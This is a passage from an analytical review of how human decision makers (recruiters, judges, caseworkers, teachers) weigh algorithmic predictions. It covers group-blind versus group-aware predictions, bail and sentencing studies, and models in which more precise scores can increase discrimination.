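If this pattern holds, telling staff to trust the machine either more or less will correct one mistake but worsen the other. An office also can't judge its staff by how often they follow the machine, because a radiologist who follows it in 80% of cases may be following it in the wrong cases.

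Asking officials to write down their own estimate before seeing the prediction makes both mistakes measurable, but may not prevent them. In the third part of the radiology experiment, participants did this for all 50 patients, and the AI helped them no more than it helped the others.

People may weigh predictions better if they know how good their own judgement is. Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses of radiologists' use of AI in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would gain from it. Radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to tell officials regularly how their past estimates turned out, which few institutions do.

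## Biased beliefs about a group and predictions that leave the group out

An official who weighs a prediction correctly can still treat a group unfairly if her general expectations about its members are wrong. Many institutions try to prevent discrimination by leaving protected characteristics out of the prediction, as the designers of the PSA did with race and gender. But the official usually knows the characteristic anyway, from the person's name, face or date of birth. Gillis and colleagues therefore ask whether she makes fairer decisions with a group-blind prediction or with a group-aware one, which uses the characteristic.

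The official in their model wants accurate estimates and follows Bayes' rule. She does not want to discriminate, but she starts out believing that two groups differ more than they do.

### A recruiter and two age groups

Suppose a recruiter estimates what performance rating, out of 100, each applicant would have after one year in a job. Half the applicants are under 50 and half are over 50, but their files are otherwise alike. Younger workers with such files actually average 62 and older ones 58, a gap of 4 points. The recruiter believes the younger ones average 61 and the older ones 49, a gap of 12 points. Her overall average of 55 is also 5 points too low.

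Individual ratings vary around the group average with a standard deviation of 20 points (a variance of 400). The recruiter knows that she may be wrong about the group averages. Her uncertainty about each has a standard deviation of 10 points (a variance of 100), and as far as she knows, her errors about the two groups are unrelated. The machine uses the ratings of 400 past workers, 200 in each age group. Its blind prediction is the average rating of all 400 workers, and its aware prediction is the average of the 200 in the applicant's age group. The recruiter knows which prediction she is seeing.

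If she gets the aware prediction, she can weight it by its precision, as in the earlier examples. Write $\sigma^2=400$ for the variance of the ratings, $\tau^2=100$ for her uncertainty and $n=400$ for the number of past workers. Her prior belief then gets a weight of

$$w=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\frac n2\tau^2}=\frac{400}{20{,}400}\approx 2\%.$$

The prediction gets the other 98% of the weight, so her gap becomes, on average, $0.02\times 12+0.98\times 4$, or about 4.2 points. She now expects a rating of 62.0 from a younger applicant and 57.8 from an older one.

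The blind prediction is about 60, but she expected 55. Younger workers may be better than she thought, or older workers may be, but she can't tell which from a single average. She was equally unsure about both groups, so she raises both estimates by the same amount, to 65.9 and 53.9, and the gap between them stays at 12 points.

The same point in algebra uses $\mu_1$ for the younger group's true average and $\mu_0$ for the older group's. In her mind, the overall average and the gap have a covariance of

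$$\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{\mu_1+\mu_0}{2},\;\mu_1-\mu_0\right)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_1)-\mathrm{Var}(\mu_0)}{2}=\frac{100-100}{2}=0.$$

Evidence about the average therefore contains no evidence about the gap.

The blind prediction makes her more accurate overall but less accurate about younger applicants. Her estimate for older applicants goes from 9 points too low to about 4 too low, while her estimate for younger applicants goes from 1 point too low to about 4 too high. She now overrates younger applicants because she learned a correct and neutral fact about past workers.

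### How the usual trade-off reverses

The table compares the recruiter with the machine. The gap is the expected difference between estimates for younger and older applicants whose files are otherwise alike. The error is the average squared error minus the 400 that comes from differences between individuals, which no group average can remove.

| How the firm makes the estimate | Gap | Error |
|---|---|---|
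| Blind prediction, applied directly | 0 | 5 |
| Aware prediction, applied directly | 4 | 2 |
| Recruiter alone | 12 | 41 |
| Recruiter with the blind prediction | 12 | 17 |
| Recruiter with the aware prediction | 4.2 | 1.9 |

If the firm applies the prediction directly, it has to choose between equal treatment and accuracy. Leaving age out removes the gap but raises the error from 2 to 5, because an estimate of 60 is 2 points wrong for both groups. If the recruiter decides, leaving age out makes the gap nearly three times as wide and the error almost nine times as large as with the prediction that uses age.

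The differences in error are small compared with the 400 that remains in every row. With that 400 included, the recruiter's total error falls only from 441 to 402 when she gets the aware prediction. For any one applicant, luck and individual ability matter far more than her beliefs about age. But luck affects both groups equally, while she takes the same number of points off every older applicant.

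The recruiter who uses the aware prediction also does slightly better than the aware prediction alone, even though her beliefs are badly wrong. Each group's average comes from only 200 workers, so it varies a little by chance, and giving 2% of the weight to a fixed prior belief reduces that variation by more than it adds in bias. The benefit is larger when there are fewer records. With only 20 past workers, the aware prediction alone would have an error of 40, compared with about 24 for the recruiter using it.

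This is complementarity in the strict sense, but it's a weak reason to employ a recruiter. In this model she has no case information and contributes only a general expectation that makes a noisy average more stable. A statistician could get a similar benefit by moving the two group averages part of the way towards each other. With 400 past workers and the best choice of how far to move them, the error would be 1.8.

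The reversal also depends on her exaggerating the gap. A recruiter who believes that age makes no difference will keep treating the two groups alike if she sees the blind prediction. If she sees the aware prediction, she learns about the real difference, and her gap rises from 0 to 3.9. A firm whose recruiters already treat older applicants equally could therefore introduce a disparity by giving recruiters the more informative prediction. Which prediction is fairer depends on staff beliefs, which few institutions have asked about.

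### The general results

Gillis and colleagues generalise the example to a machine with data on many past cases. They assume two groups, a finite number of combinations of other features, and outcomes that are normally distributed around their average with a known, constant variance. The official minimises her expected squared error and learns only from the prediction for the case in front of her. Her beliefs no longer need to follow a normal distribution.

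When decisions are automated, leaving group membership out of the predictions removes the disparity between people with the same features but makes the predictions less accurate wherever the groups really differ. When the predictions assist an official who believes the groups differ more than they do, leaving out group membership can increase that disparity and make her decisions less accurate.

With enough records, a decision maker who sees predictions that use group membership learns each group's true average, and therefore the true gap, unless she had ruled that gap out in advance. If the predictions leave group membership out, she learns only the average of the two groups combined, which can fit a wide gap as well as a narrow one.

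In the example, the blind prediction did not change her gap because the groups were the same size and she was equally unsure about both. In other cases it can widen or narrow the gap. Suppose she knows that 80% of a very large set of past workers were under 50. The blind prediction is then 61.2, higher than the 58.6 she expected. Younger workers account for most of that average, so she attributes most of the surprise to them, and her gap widens from 12 points to 14.3. If 80% had been over 50, she would have attributed most of the surprise to older workers, and her gap would have narrowed to 5.5.

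If she had also started with a much lower opinion of all applicants, the blind prediction could have reduced her gap to below the true 4 points. So the aware prediction is sure to produce the smaller gap only if she would still exaggerate the difference after learning the overall average. That seems likely for someone with a strong stereotype and a fairly accurate idea of how applicants do overall, but an institution can't assume it.

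### Guessing scores on a maths test

Gillis and colleagues tested the model by asking people to guess how others had done on a six-question maths test. According to their registration, they planned to recruit 1,250 American adults, who would each make guesses about up to 12 test-takers and earn more for closer guesses. Participants saw each test-taker's gender and age, and whether the person had a four-year college degree.

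Participants also saw an average score from a separate sample of test-takers, which served as the machine prediction. The average covered everyone in the sample, people in the test-taker's age range, or people in that age range with the same education. For each of these, some participants saw an average for men and women together and others saw one for the test-taker's own gender, for six conditions in total.

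With the blind averages, participants guessed on average that men had done better than women, when in fact women had done better. With the aware averages, the difference between guesses for women and men was indistinguishable from zero. Seeing separate averages for each gender therefore moved participants towards the truth, as the model predicts, but they still did not recognise that women had scored higher.

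This comparison weights the guesses so that the profiles reflect the mix of people who took the test, so it does not hold age and education equal. When Gillis and colleagues compared men and women with similar profiles, participants did not seem to rate the women lower. The participants seemed instead to misunderstand how the link between maths scores and both education and age differs for men and women.

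In a made-up example, half of the men but only a quarter of the women have degrees. A participant guesses 4 correct answers for anyone with a degree and 3 for anyone without. Her average guess is 3.5 for men and 3.25 for women, although she makes the same guess for men and women with the same education. If women without degrees average 3.6, she is underrating them because of her beliefs about degrees. The average for women without degrees would correct that mistake, but the average for everyone without a degree might not.

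This weakens the link between the experiment and the theory. The model is about an official who rates one group lower when everything else is equal, and the experiment showed little sign of such people. The experiment does support a broader version of the argument, in which separate information about each group corrects mistakes that a combined average hides. The registration describes the main test as a comparison of average evaluations and does not mention the weighting, so that choice also deserves some scrutiny.

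Gillis and colleagues called these results preliminary in the March 2023 version and last revised the public paper that September. In the abstract of a June 2025 talk, they say the experiment "confirms" that leaving out protected characteristics can have unintended consequences for fairness. They also say the model now covers the decision-maker's preferences as well as her beliefs. The abstract contains no new figures.

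### The same prediction with and without gender

The experiment did not record what participants believed about men and women before they saw the averages. Wömmel (2025), in *On Human Factors in Machine Fairness*, recorded such prior beliefs in a hiring experiment with 1,251 American adults.

Participants saw short CVs for eight people who had taken a maths and science test, and estimated each person's chance of being in the top half of 400 test-takers. They then saw an algorithm's prediction for each person and could revise their estimates. Finally, they chose whom to hire. Hiring someone from the top half earned them $5, hiring anyone else earned nothing, and not hiring let them keep $2.50. Someone who cared only about money would therefore hire anyone with a better than even chance of being in the top half.

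Gender did not predict performance on this test, but people expected it to. In a separate survey, 300 adults estimated, on average, a 56% chance that a top performer was male. The algorithm relied mainly on each candidate's result on a similar test, so its predictions for the eight candidates were the same whether or not it used gender. Wömmel told one group that gender was among the inputs and another that it was not. In a third group, the algorithm used gender but not whether the candidate was born in an odd or even month.

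Someone who follows Bayes' rule might have good reason to treat identical predictions differently. Suppose a man and a woman get the same favourable prediction, and a participant expects men to do better. If the algorithm used gender, the participant learns that gender makes no difference between these two. If it did not, the participant can still think that the man is a little better than his prediction and the woman a little worse.

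Participants changed their estimates less when the algorithm left out gender, and they discriminated more by gender when hiring. Leaving out the month of birth had no such effect, so people were reacting specifically to the missing gender variable. This broadly supports Gillis and colleagues, although their model predicts that the reaction depends on a person's prior beliefs about gender, and here it did not. Wömmel concludes that people saw the gender-blind algorithm as less informative, whether or not their own beliefs were accurate, and describes the evidence as suggestive.

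The difference affects what an institution should do. If officials lack information about the gap between groups, the institution can tell them what the gap is and still keep gender out of the prediction. If they distrust any prediction that leaves out gender, the institution has to persuade them that the prediction is accurate. That may be difficult, because the participants already knew that the algorithm was highly predictive.

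### Beliefs that do not move

The recruiter in the example changes her mind easily because she recognizes how uncertain her beliefs are. If she held the same beliefs but thought her averages were accurate to within about 1 point instead of 10, $\tau^2$ would be 1 and the weight on her prior belief would rise from 2% to 67%. With the aware prediction, her gap would then be 9.3 points and her error 18.4. The aware prediction would still help her, but the firm would do far better to apply it directly.

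Real people may also resist evidence because they dislike what it implies. *Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market* (2022) found in an experiment that employers' response to information about the productivity of Black and White workers depended on their implicit biases, which are associations people may hold without knowing it. If the most prejudiced officials learn least from an aware prediction, the people they treat worst will benefit least from it.

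*Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?* (Khan, 2023) shows that better predictions, even unbiased ones, can increase discrimination if biased evaluators do not correct their beliefs fully and immediately. Suppose a recruiter always subtracts 8 points from her estimate for an older applicant and interviews anyone she then scores above 60. A younger and an older applicant both merit a rating of 65. If her information has random errors of about 10 points, the younger applicant has a 69% chance of an interview and the older one 38%. If a new prediction cuts those errors to 2 points, the chances become 99% and 7%.

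The rough information sometimes made the older applicant look better than he was, which gave him a chance despite her bias. The precise prediction makes that much less likely. For two stronger applicants who would each earn 75, an equally precise prediction would close the gap, because the older one is clearly above 60 even after losing 8 points. So whether discrimination rises overall depends on how many applicants are close to the threshold. JDI's *Fairness in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026), a Canadian policy paper, warns that a widening disparity after an institution adopts a prediction does not by itself identify the source of the unfairness. In this example, someone who audited only the prediction would find nothing wrong with it.

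### Dislike instead of mistaken belief

Economists usually explain discrimination by either taste or beliefs. Taste-based discrimination means treating a group worse out of dislike for its members, or better out of a liking for them. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2021) point out in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that beliefs about a group may be inaccurate, which makes it harder to tell from decisions alone whether taste or beliefs caused the discrimination.

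Suppose a second recruiter correctly believes that younger applicants average 62 and older ones 58, but she dislikes working with older people and marks each older applicant down by another 8 points. Her decisions show the same 12-point gap as the first recruiter's. She learns nothing new from the aware prediction, so her gap stays at 12, as it does with the blind one.

A firm could learn why its recruiters discriminate by showing them predictions that take group membership into account. If the gap between groups narrows, mistaken beliefs were at least part of the reason. If the gap does not change, the reason could be dislike of the group or a belief too firm for evidence to shift. Better information won't help in that case, so the firm needs to limit recruiters' discretion or review their decisions.

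Wömmel found that about 26% of participants made hiring decisions that their own final estimates could not explain. These choices mostly favoured women, so they probably reflected a preference and not just carelessness. The share was similar for every version of the algorithm. The participants had little more than a few dollars at stake and would never meet the people they hired, so the figure is a poor guide to how common such preferences are in real hiring. But it suggests that part of the disparity in human decisions will remain whatever inputs the prediction uses.

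### Other ideas of fairness

The aware prediction can't bring the recruiter closer to the truth than the ratings it is based on. If supervisors have unfairly marked older workers down, part of the 4-point gap is the supervisors' bias, and the recruiter will take on that bias too.

The disparity in this model is only one measure of fairness, even when the ratings are accurate. It compares people whose other characteristics are equal, so any difference in how the firm treats a younger and an older applicant with the same file counts as a disparity. Someone who cares about how many members of each group are accepted could reach a different conclusion, even under automation.

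*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes algorithms for American college admissions that predict which students will have a college grade average below 2.75. If the college holds the share of such students at 14% of those it admits, 7% of admitted students are Black when the algorithm leaves out race and 19% when it uses race. The race-aware algorithm also ranks students better, because test scores and other school results predict college grades differently for Black and White students. The race-blind algorithm places some students in the second-riskiest tenth whom the race-aware algorithm places in the safest tenth.

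The race-aware algorithm gives different predictions to Black and White students with the same school record, which counts as a disparity under the measure that Gillis and colleagues use. But it reduces the disparity in who gets into college. Changing the measure of fairness is therefore enough to remove the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy here, even without a human decision-maker.

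Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, judge fairness by how far an algorithm's accuracy differs between groups. They consider a designer who controls which inputs are available while someone else, who may have different aims, chooses the algorithm. Whether the designer should ban an input generally depends on how much she cares about fairness and accuracy. But for inputs that they call group-balanced, banning group identity is a mistake whatever her preferences. Roughly, inputs are group-balanced if neither group has the more accurate predictions both when the algorithm is tuned for that group and when it is tuned for the other. This result holds even if nobody has a false belief, so the case against leaving out group identity does not rest entirely on officials being biased.

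*Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (2020) describes the view that it is wrong in itself, whatever the results, to let a protected characteristic affect what someone receives. On this view, a 4.2-point gap that the firm calculated from age could be worse than a 12-point gap that it did not intend.

The objection is more convincing under automation, where leaving out age keeps it from directly affecting the decision. A recruiter who sees a date of birth will use it whether or not the prediction accounts for age, and if the prediction doesn't, she is left relying on a stereotype. Still, failing to correct a recruiter's bias is morally different from building age into an official tool, and the numbers in the table can't settle how much that difference matters. Whether the law allows the tool is a separate question.

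A firm that accepts the objection can instead hide the applicant's age from both the recruiter and the machine, if the rest of the file doesn't reveal it. Or it can keep age out of individual predictions but teach recruiters what past records show about older and younger workers in general. If they believed those records, their gap would fall to about 4 points, much as it would with the aware prediction.

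### Learning from many predictions

The official in the model learns from one prediction at a time. Gillis and colleagues assume that she cannot see the whole prediction formula or finds it too complicated to learn from. A recruiter who uses the tool every day might do better, even if it leaves out age.

Suppose the firm advertises in two places. Among past workers from the first, 80% were under 50, and among those from the second, 20% were. If the source of the application makes no other difference, the blind prediction is 61.2 for the first and 58.8 for the second. This 2.4-point difference comes from a 60-percentage-point difference in the share of younger workers, so a recruiter could work out that the full gap between younger and older workers is $2.4/0.6$, or 4 points. In practice, workers from the two sources will differ in other ways, and the recruiter would have to know the age mix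 of the training data. Few recruiters could work out the gap themselves, but an analyst at the firm could do it for them.

She could also learn from how her hires perform, but she never sees how the applicants she rejects would have performed. Suppose she hires anyone she expects to score above 55. Without a prediction, she expects 49 from older applicants with such files, so she never hires one and never finds out that they average 58. With the blind prediction she expects 53.9, so she still hires none. With the aware prediction she expects 57.8, so she starts to hire them and can check her belief against their work.

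## How officials respond differently to the same score for different groups

A score can treat two groups alike and still lead to unequal decisions, because officials may follow it more often for one group than the other. For example, a benefits agency's score might flag 100 people in each of two groups for a fraud investigation, and caseworkers might follow the flag for 90 people in the first group but only 60 in the second. If 30 of the flagged people in each group have committed fraud, the flags are equally accurate for both groups, and an audit of the score would find nothing wrong.

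If the caseworkers know nothing useful about who is guilty, they will investigate about 63 innocent people in the first group and 42 in the second. But they may have good reasons to override the score more often in the second group. Perhaps 40 people in that group had sent in documents that explained the flagged payments, and only 10 in the first group had. Each group's override rate would be unchanged, but the caseworkers would have used case information correctly.

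Caseworkers can also investigate people whom the score did not flag. For a group $g$, write $f_g$ for the share of people the score flags, $a_g$ for the share of flags that caseworkers follow, and $o_g$ for the share of unflagged people they investigate anyway. The share of the group they investigate is

$$r_g=f_g\,a_g+(1-f_g)\,o_g.$$

If each group has 1,000 members and caseworkers investigate 3% of unflagged people in the first and 1% in the second, they investigate a total of 117 people in the first group and 69 in the second, counting both flagged and unflagged people. An audit that looks only at how often the score flags each group, $f_g$, misses differences in how often caseworkers investigate flagged and unflagged people.

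### Following a score when it fits an expectation

Selective agreement means giving a score more weight when it matches what the official already expected. It is easy to confuse with the ordinary effect of a prior belief. Suppose a caseworker thinks 30% of claimants in one group and 15% in another commit fraud, and she investigates anyone she thinks is more than 50% likely to have done so. A flag that is three times as likely to appear for a fraudulent claimant as for an honest one raises her estimates to 56% and 35%, so she investigates only the flagged claimant from the first group. She gives the flag its full weight both times, and her decisions differ only because of her prior beliefs about the groups.

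In selective agreement, the official gives the flag less weight when it contradicts what she expected. If she halved its weight whenever it surprised her, her estimate for the second group would rise only to 23%. To detect this, researchers need to know both what she decided and how much her estimate changed after she saw the score.

*Disparate Interactions* (2019), by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, reports an experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Participants predicted defendants' risk with or without a risk assessment. The assessment led to higher predictions for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. Even participants who saw the assessment's predictions did worse than the assessment alone, and they could not judge how accurate it was. Because the participants were not judges, the experiment is better evidence that people can react this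 way than of how common the reaction is in court.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger European experiment with people who do this sort of work. The researchers first had 528 Italians and Germans add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to pay back, then trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models were group-blind and used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly.

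1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned more if the person they chose did better. About a third had no AI, a third saw the fair AI's grades, and a third saw the generic AI's grades. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI.

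Before choosing, participants had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit these preferences and followed the generic AI more often when its advice matched them. Another of their results suggests a simpler explanation than selective agreement, because a participant's stated preferences affected her choices by the same amount whether she had the fair AI, the generic AI or none. Someone who always gives German applicants a small advantage will agree with an AI more often when it favours a German, even if its grades influence all her choices equally. The experiment therefore shows that people still act on discriminatory preferences when they have an AI, but it gives little sign that participants weighed its advice selectively.

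### Uneven leniency in Kentucky

In Kentucky, pretrial officers scored each arrested person from 0 to 24 using 12 yes-or-no questions, and a judge then set bail by telephone. The judge heard whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but not the exact score. In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges set no money bail for people at low or moderate risk. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that in the months before the law, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of these defendants without money bail.

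The law did not change how officers calculated the score. This let Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimate the effect of the recommendation by comparing the change in decisions in low- and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases, which had no recommendation. The comparison covers about 142,000 cases and controls for the exact score, the charge and many other characteristics.

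The recommendation raised the share of defendants released without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, the rates were similar, at about 31% and 30%. After the law, among defendants with low or moderate scores, white defendants were about 10 points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail. Among high-risk defendants, there was no consistent racial gap before or after the law.

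The score accounts for part of the gap, because white defendants more often scored low enough to get the recommendation. If judges had always followed it, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

Albright found that most of the difference came from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges following the recommendation for white defendants and ignoring it for Black ones. In a simplified example, a rural judge and a city judge each have 1,000 low-risk cases.

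| Judge | White defendants | Black defendants | Share released without money bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 900 | 100 | 60% of each group |
| City | 500 | 500 | 30% of each group |

Each judge treats Black and white defendants the same. But across the two courts, 49% of white defendants avoid money bail and only 35% of Black defendants do, because a larger share of Black defendants appear before the stricter judge.

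In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. When Albright let the estimated response to the law vary by judge, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. The recommendation's effect was about 4 points smaller for every 10 percentage points higher the Black share of a judge's caseload was.

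Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame. Kentucky's judges are elected, and if someone they release commits a crime, the judges can point out that the legislature recommended release. Judges in more racially mixed counties may have expected less protection. This explanation is plausible, but the data provide no direct test of it. The link with the share of Black defendants loses statistical significance once the analysis controls for whether a county is rural, so some other difference between urban and rural counties could be responsible.

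The cause of the gap affects what the state should do. If the gap comes from differences between courts, telling judges to treat the Black and white defendants in their own courts alike would not remove it. The state would have to find out why some courts barely changed their decisions. Equal treatment within a court also doesn't rule out discrimination, since a judge might stay strict with everyone because of who most of her defendants are.

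A later version of the paper (Albright, 2025) estimates that the recommendation increased release without money bail by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off, down from 50% in the 2024 version. The new estimate accounts for judges who had not asked about risk levels before the law required it. The later version's abstract and conclusion do not report the racial differences in Kentucky, so those findings rest on the 2024 version, though they agree with an earlier study of the same law by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson.

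Release without money bail also differs from release from jail, because some people pay bail and get out. A brief on Kentucky and Virginia from the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, reports that reforms meant to keep low-risk people out of jail had little or no effect on incarceration in either state. It also found that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed recommendations.

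### Leniency as a policy in Virginia

Judges in Virginia received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that people with higher scores then got longer sentences and people with lower scores got shorter ones. But judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, even though young people are more likely to reoffend and being young raises the score.

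Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less responsible for what they do. A judge can believe a 19-year-old's high score and still think he deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that judges departed from recommendations systematically, in ways that suggest they had other aims. The researchers detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

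A court could defend leniency towards young defendants as a policy, but not leniency towards one race. According to Albright, the Virginia study also found that judges were more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score. Override rates alone cannot show whether a judge is pursuing a legitimate aim or discriminating, so a court needs judges to record their reasons. Even then, a judge may cite youth more readily for defendants of one race. The court could check this by comparing how often she cites it for Black and white defendants of the same age.

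### Harsh mistakes with a machine's label

An official's willingness to correct a score can also depend on whether the score is too harsh or too lenient. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. The mark was always wrong, and a list beside it showed which of the five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was.

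Teachers then gave their own mark. In the harsh version, their marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had proposed the 5, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased this error by 0.3 points, or 22%. In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is imprecise and is compatible with the label reducing the error by 0.6 points or increasing it by 0.4.

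Goulas and colleagues attribute the harsh result mainly to teachers' views of the AI's ability and responsibility. This explanation is less well supported than the result itself. The researchers asked teachers for these views after the marking, and even in the harsh version teachers on average rated the AI as less able than a colleague, so it is hard to see why they would defer to it for its ability.

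The experiment did not vary who the student was, so it is not direct evidence of discrimination. But if an AI marked one group's work too low more often than another's, teachers' deference to it would hurt that group more. Suppose it marked 20% of one group's work too low and 10% of the other's, and teachers left 1.6 points of each mistake uncorrected. The first group would then lose, on average, 0.16 points more per piece of work than the second. If teachers thought the marks came from a colleague and left 1.4 points uncorrected, the gap would be 0.14 points. On these figures, whether the marks are labelled as coming from an AI or a colleague matters much less than the difference in how often the mistakes occur.

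### Reading the same evidence differently

An official can give a score the same weight for two groups and still decide differently because she reads the rest of the file differently. Suppose two claimants, one from each group, both have a 30% chance of fraud according to the score, and both give the same vague explanation for a missing payslip. The explanation is uninformative, with a likelihood ratio of 1. If the caseworker hears it as evasive from one claimant (a ratio of 1.5) and as honest confusion from the other (a ratio of two thirds), her estimates become 39% and 22%. She will think she relied on case information, but her general expectation about each group shaped how she interpreted it.

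In *Seeing What Is Representative*, Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2023) isolated this kind of distortion in an experiment with 241 Americans and no machine prediction. Participants estimated a number for each member of two fictional groups. The numbers averaged 60 in the orange group and 40 in the green group, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. Participants saw these distributions on the screen and learned each member's group. Then they saw the member's number as black dots for a quarter of a second, too briefly to count them.

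Someone who aims only for accuracy and combines a blurred impression with a group average should give a higher estimate for an orange person than for a green person with the same number of dots. But her estimates should still be right on average within each group. In the second half of the experiment, participants' estimates were about 1.8 points too high on average for orange people and 1.7 points too low for green people, so they seemed to see more dots when they expected more.

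The formula that Esponda and colleagues use splits the gap between estimates for people with the same true number into two parts:

$$\text{gap}=\omega\,(\mu_h-\mu_l)+(1-\omega)\,(\Delta_h-\Delta_l).$$

Here $\omega$ is the weight on the group average, $\mu_h$ and $\mu_l$ are the two group averages, and $\Delta_h$ and $\Delta_l$ are the distortions in what participants saw. Participants gave the averages a weight of about 0.18, and the distortions were about +2.2 and −2.2 points. The group averages therefore contributed about 3.6 points to the gap, and misreading the dots contributed another 3.6.

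The misreading mostly disappeared when participants saw the dots before they learned the group, at least once they had some practice. It also disappeared when each participant judged members of only one group. In both cases the gap shrank without any loss of accuracy. An institution could therefore change the order of information with little downside. For example, a caseworker could read a transcript with the name removed, rate how convincing the explanation is, and then see the rest of the file.

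Better reasoning would not always narrow the gap, because participants trusted their own impression of the dots too much. Someone who used Bayes' rule correctly would have put a weight of about 0.44 on the group averages, producing a gap of nearly 9 points even without any misreading. An institution that also objects to this gap has to accept some loss of accuracy. The experiment used dots and invented groups, so it cannot show how large the distortion is when officials read files about real people. The distortion persisted even though participants learned the right answer after every round, which officials rarely do.

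### How a more precise score can increase discrimination

In the cases so far, officials respond to a score differently for different people. But discrimination can also rise when an official's bias stays the same and only the score becomes more precise, as in the earlier example of the recruiter who always marked older applicants down. That example is based on a model by Khan, in which a loan officer adds a fixed amount to every minority applicant's predicted risk.

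Write $y$ for an applicant's true risk of default, $\lambda$ for the risk above which the officer refuses a loan, $\mu$ for the amount she adds for minority applicants, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the score's random errors. The score is right on average for both groups. The difference in the chance of approval between a white and a minority applicant with the same true risk is

$$D(y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda-y}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda-\mu-y}{\sigma}\right),$$

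where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The table applies this formula to a threshold of 50% and a bias of 10 percentage points.

| True risk of default | Approval gap with errors of 10 points | Approval gap with errors of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6 points | 0 points |
| 35% | 24 points | 1 point |
| 45% | 38 points | 99 points |
| 55% | 24 points | 1 point |
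| 65% | 6 points | 0 points |

An applicant with a true risk of 45% should get a loan, but if he belongs to the minority, the officer treats him as a 55% risk and approves him only if the score errs in his favor. Khan proves that the approval gap cannot shrink as precision rises for anyone whose true risk lies between $\lambda-\mu$ and $\lambda$, here between 40% and 50%. For people well outside that range, the officer's bias has almost no effect on the decision when the score is precise.

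The total effect depends on how many applicants are in each row. With 100 minority applicants at each of the five risks, the bias denies about 99 of them a loan with the rough score and 100 with the precise one. With 300 applicants at 45% and 100 at each of the other risks, switching from the rough score to the precise one raises the number from 175 to 298. With 300 at 35%, 300 at 55% and 100 at each of the other risks, it lowers the number from 195 to 102. A lender could estimate which case applies from the distribution of its scores and a rough idea of how large its officers' bias is.

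The model's weak point is its assumption that the officer's bias stays fixed. Suppose her bias comes from a mistaken belief that minority applicants are 20 points riskier on average, and she thinks risks within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the score's errors also have a standard deviation of 10 points, Bayes' rule gives her belief half the weight, so she adds 10 points to a minority applicant's risk. If the errors fall to 2 points, her belief gets only 4% of the weight and she adds less than 1 point, so the more precise score would remove most of the discrimination.

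Khan argues that officials often cannot adjust like this soon after a new tool arrives, because they decide quickly, get little feedback, and may not know how the tool works or that it is more precise. A bias that comes from dislike rather than belief would also stay fixed, however well the official understood the score. The danger is therefore greatest where the bias is of this kind, or just after an institution improves its score without telling staff how reliable it has become.

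Gaudeul and colleagues, citing Khan's model, tested whether an AI makes it easier for people to act on their own discriminatory preferences and found that it did not. This finding is mildly reassuring, but the experiment is a weak test of the model because participants followed the AI too little for it to have made their decisions much more precise, and because they chose between two people instead of applying a fixed threshold.

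### When a score narrows a disparity

In the same European experiment, participants without an AI chose women more often than men whose other characteristics were equal. This difference disappeared with the fair AI, but the fair AI did not reduce discrimination by nationality.

One likely reason is that participants cared less about gender. They rated it the least important of the six characteristics, below nationality, where both Italians and Germans tended to prefer applicants from their own country. Neutral advice may be enough to change a weak preference but not a strong one. Participants who saw the generic AI ended up favouring men, so the narrowing depended on what the AI recommended and not on careful supervision.

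A recommendation's effect on racial disparity also depends on how large the disparity was beforehand. Before Kentucky's law, judges set money bail about equally often for Black and white defendants, so there was little disparity to remove. The recommendation was the same for every defendant with a given score, but judges responded to it differently for Black and white defendants, which created a disparity.

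A simple calculation shows how these conditions interact. Suppose a court releases a share $r_g$ of low-risk defendants from group $g$, a new score recommends releasing all of them, and the court moves a fraction $k_g$ of the way towards that recommendation. The new release rate is

$$r_g+k_g\,(1-r_g).$$

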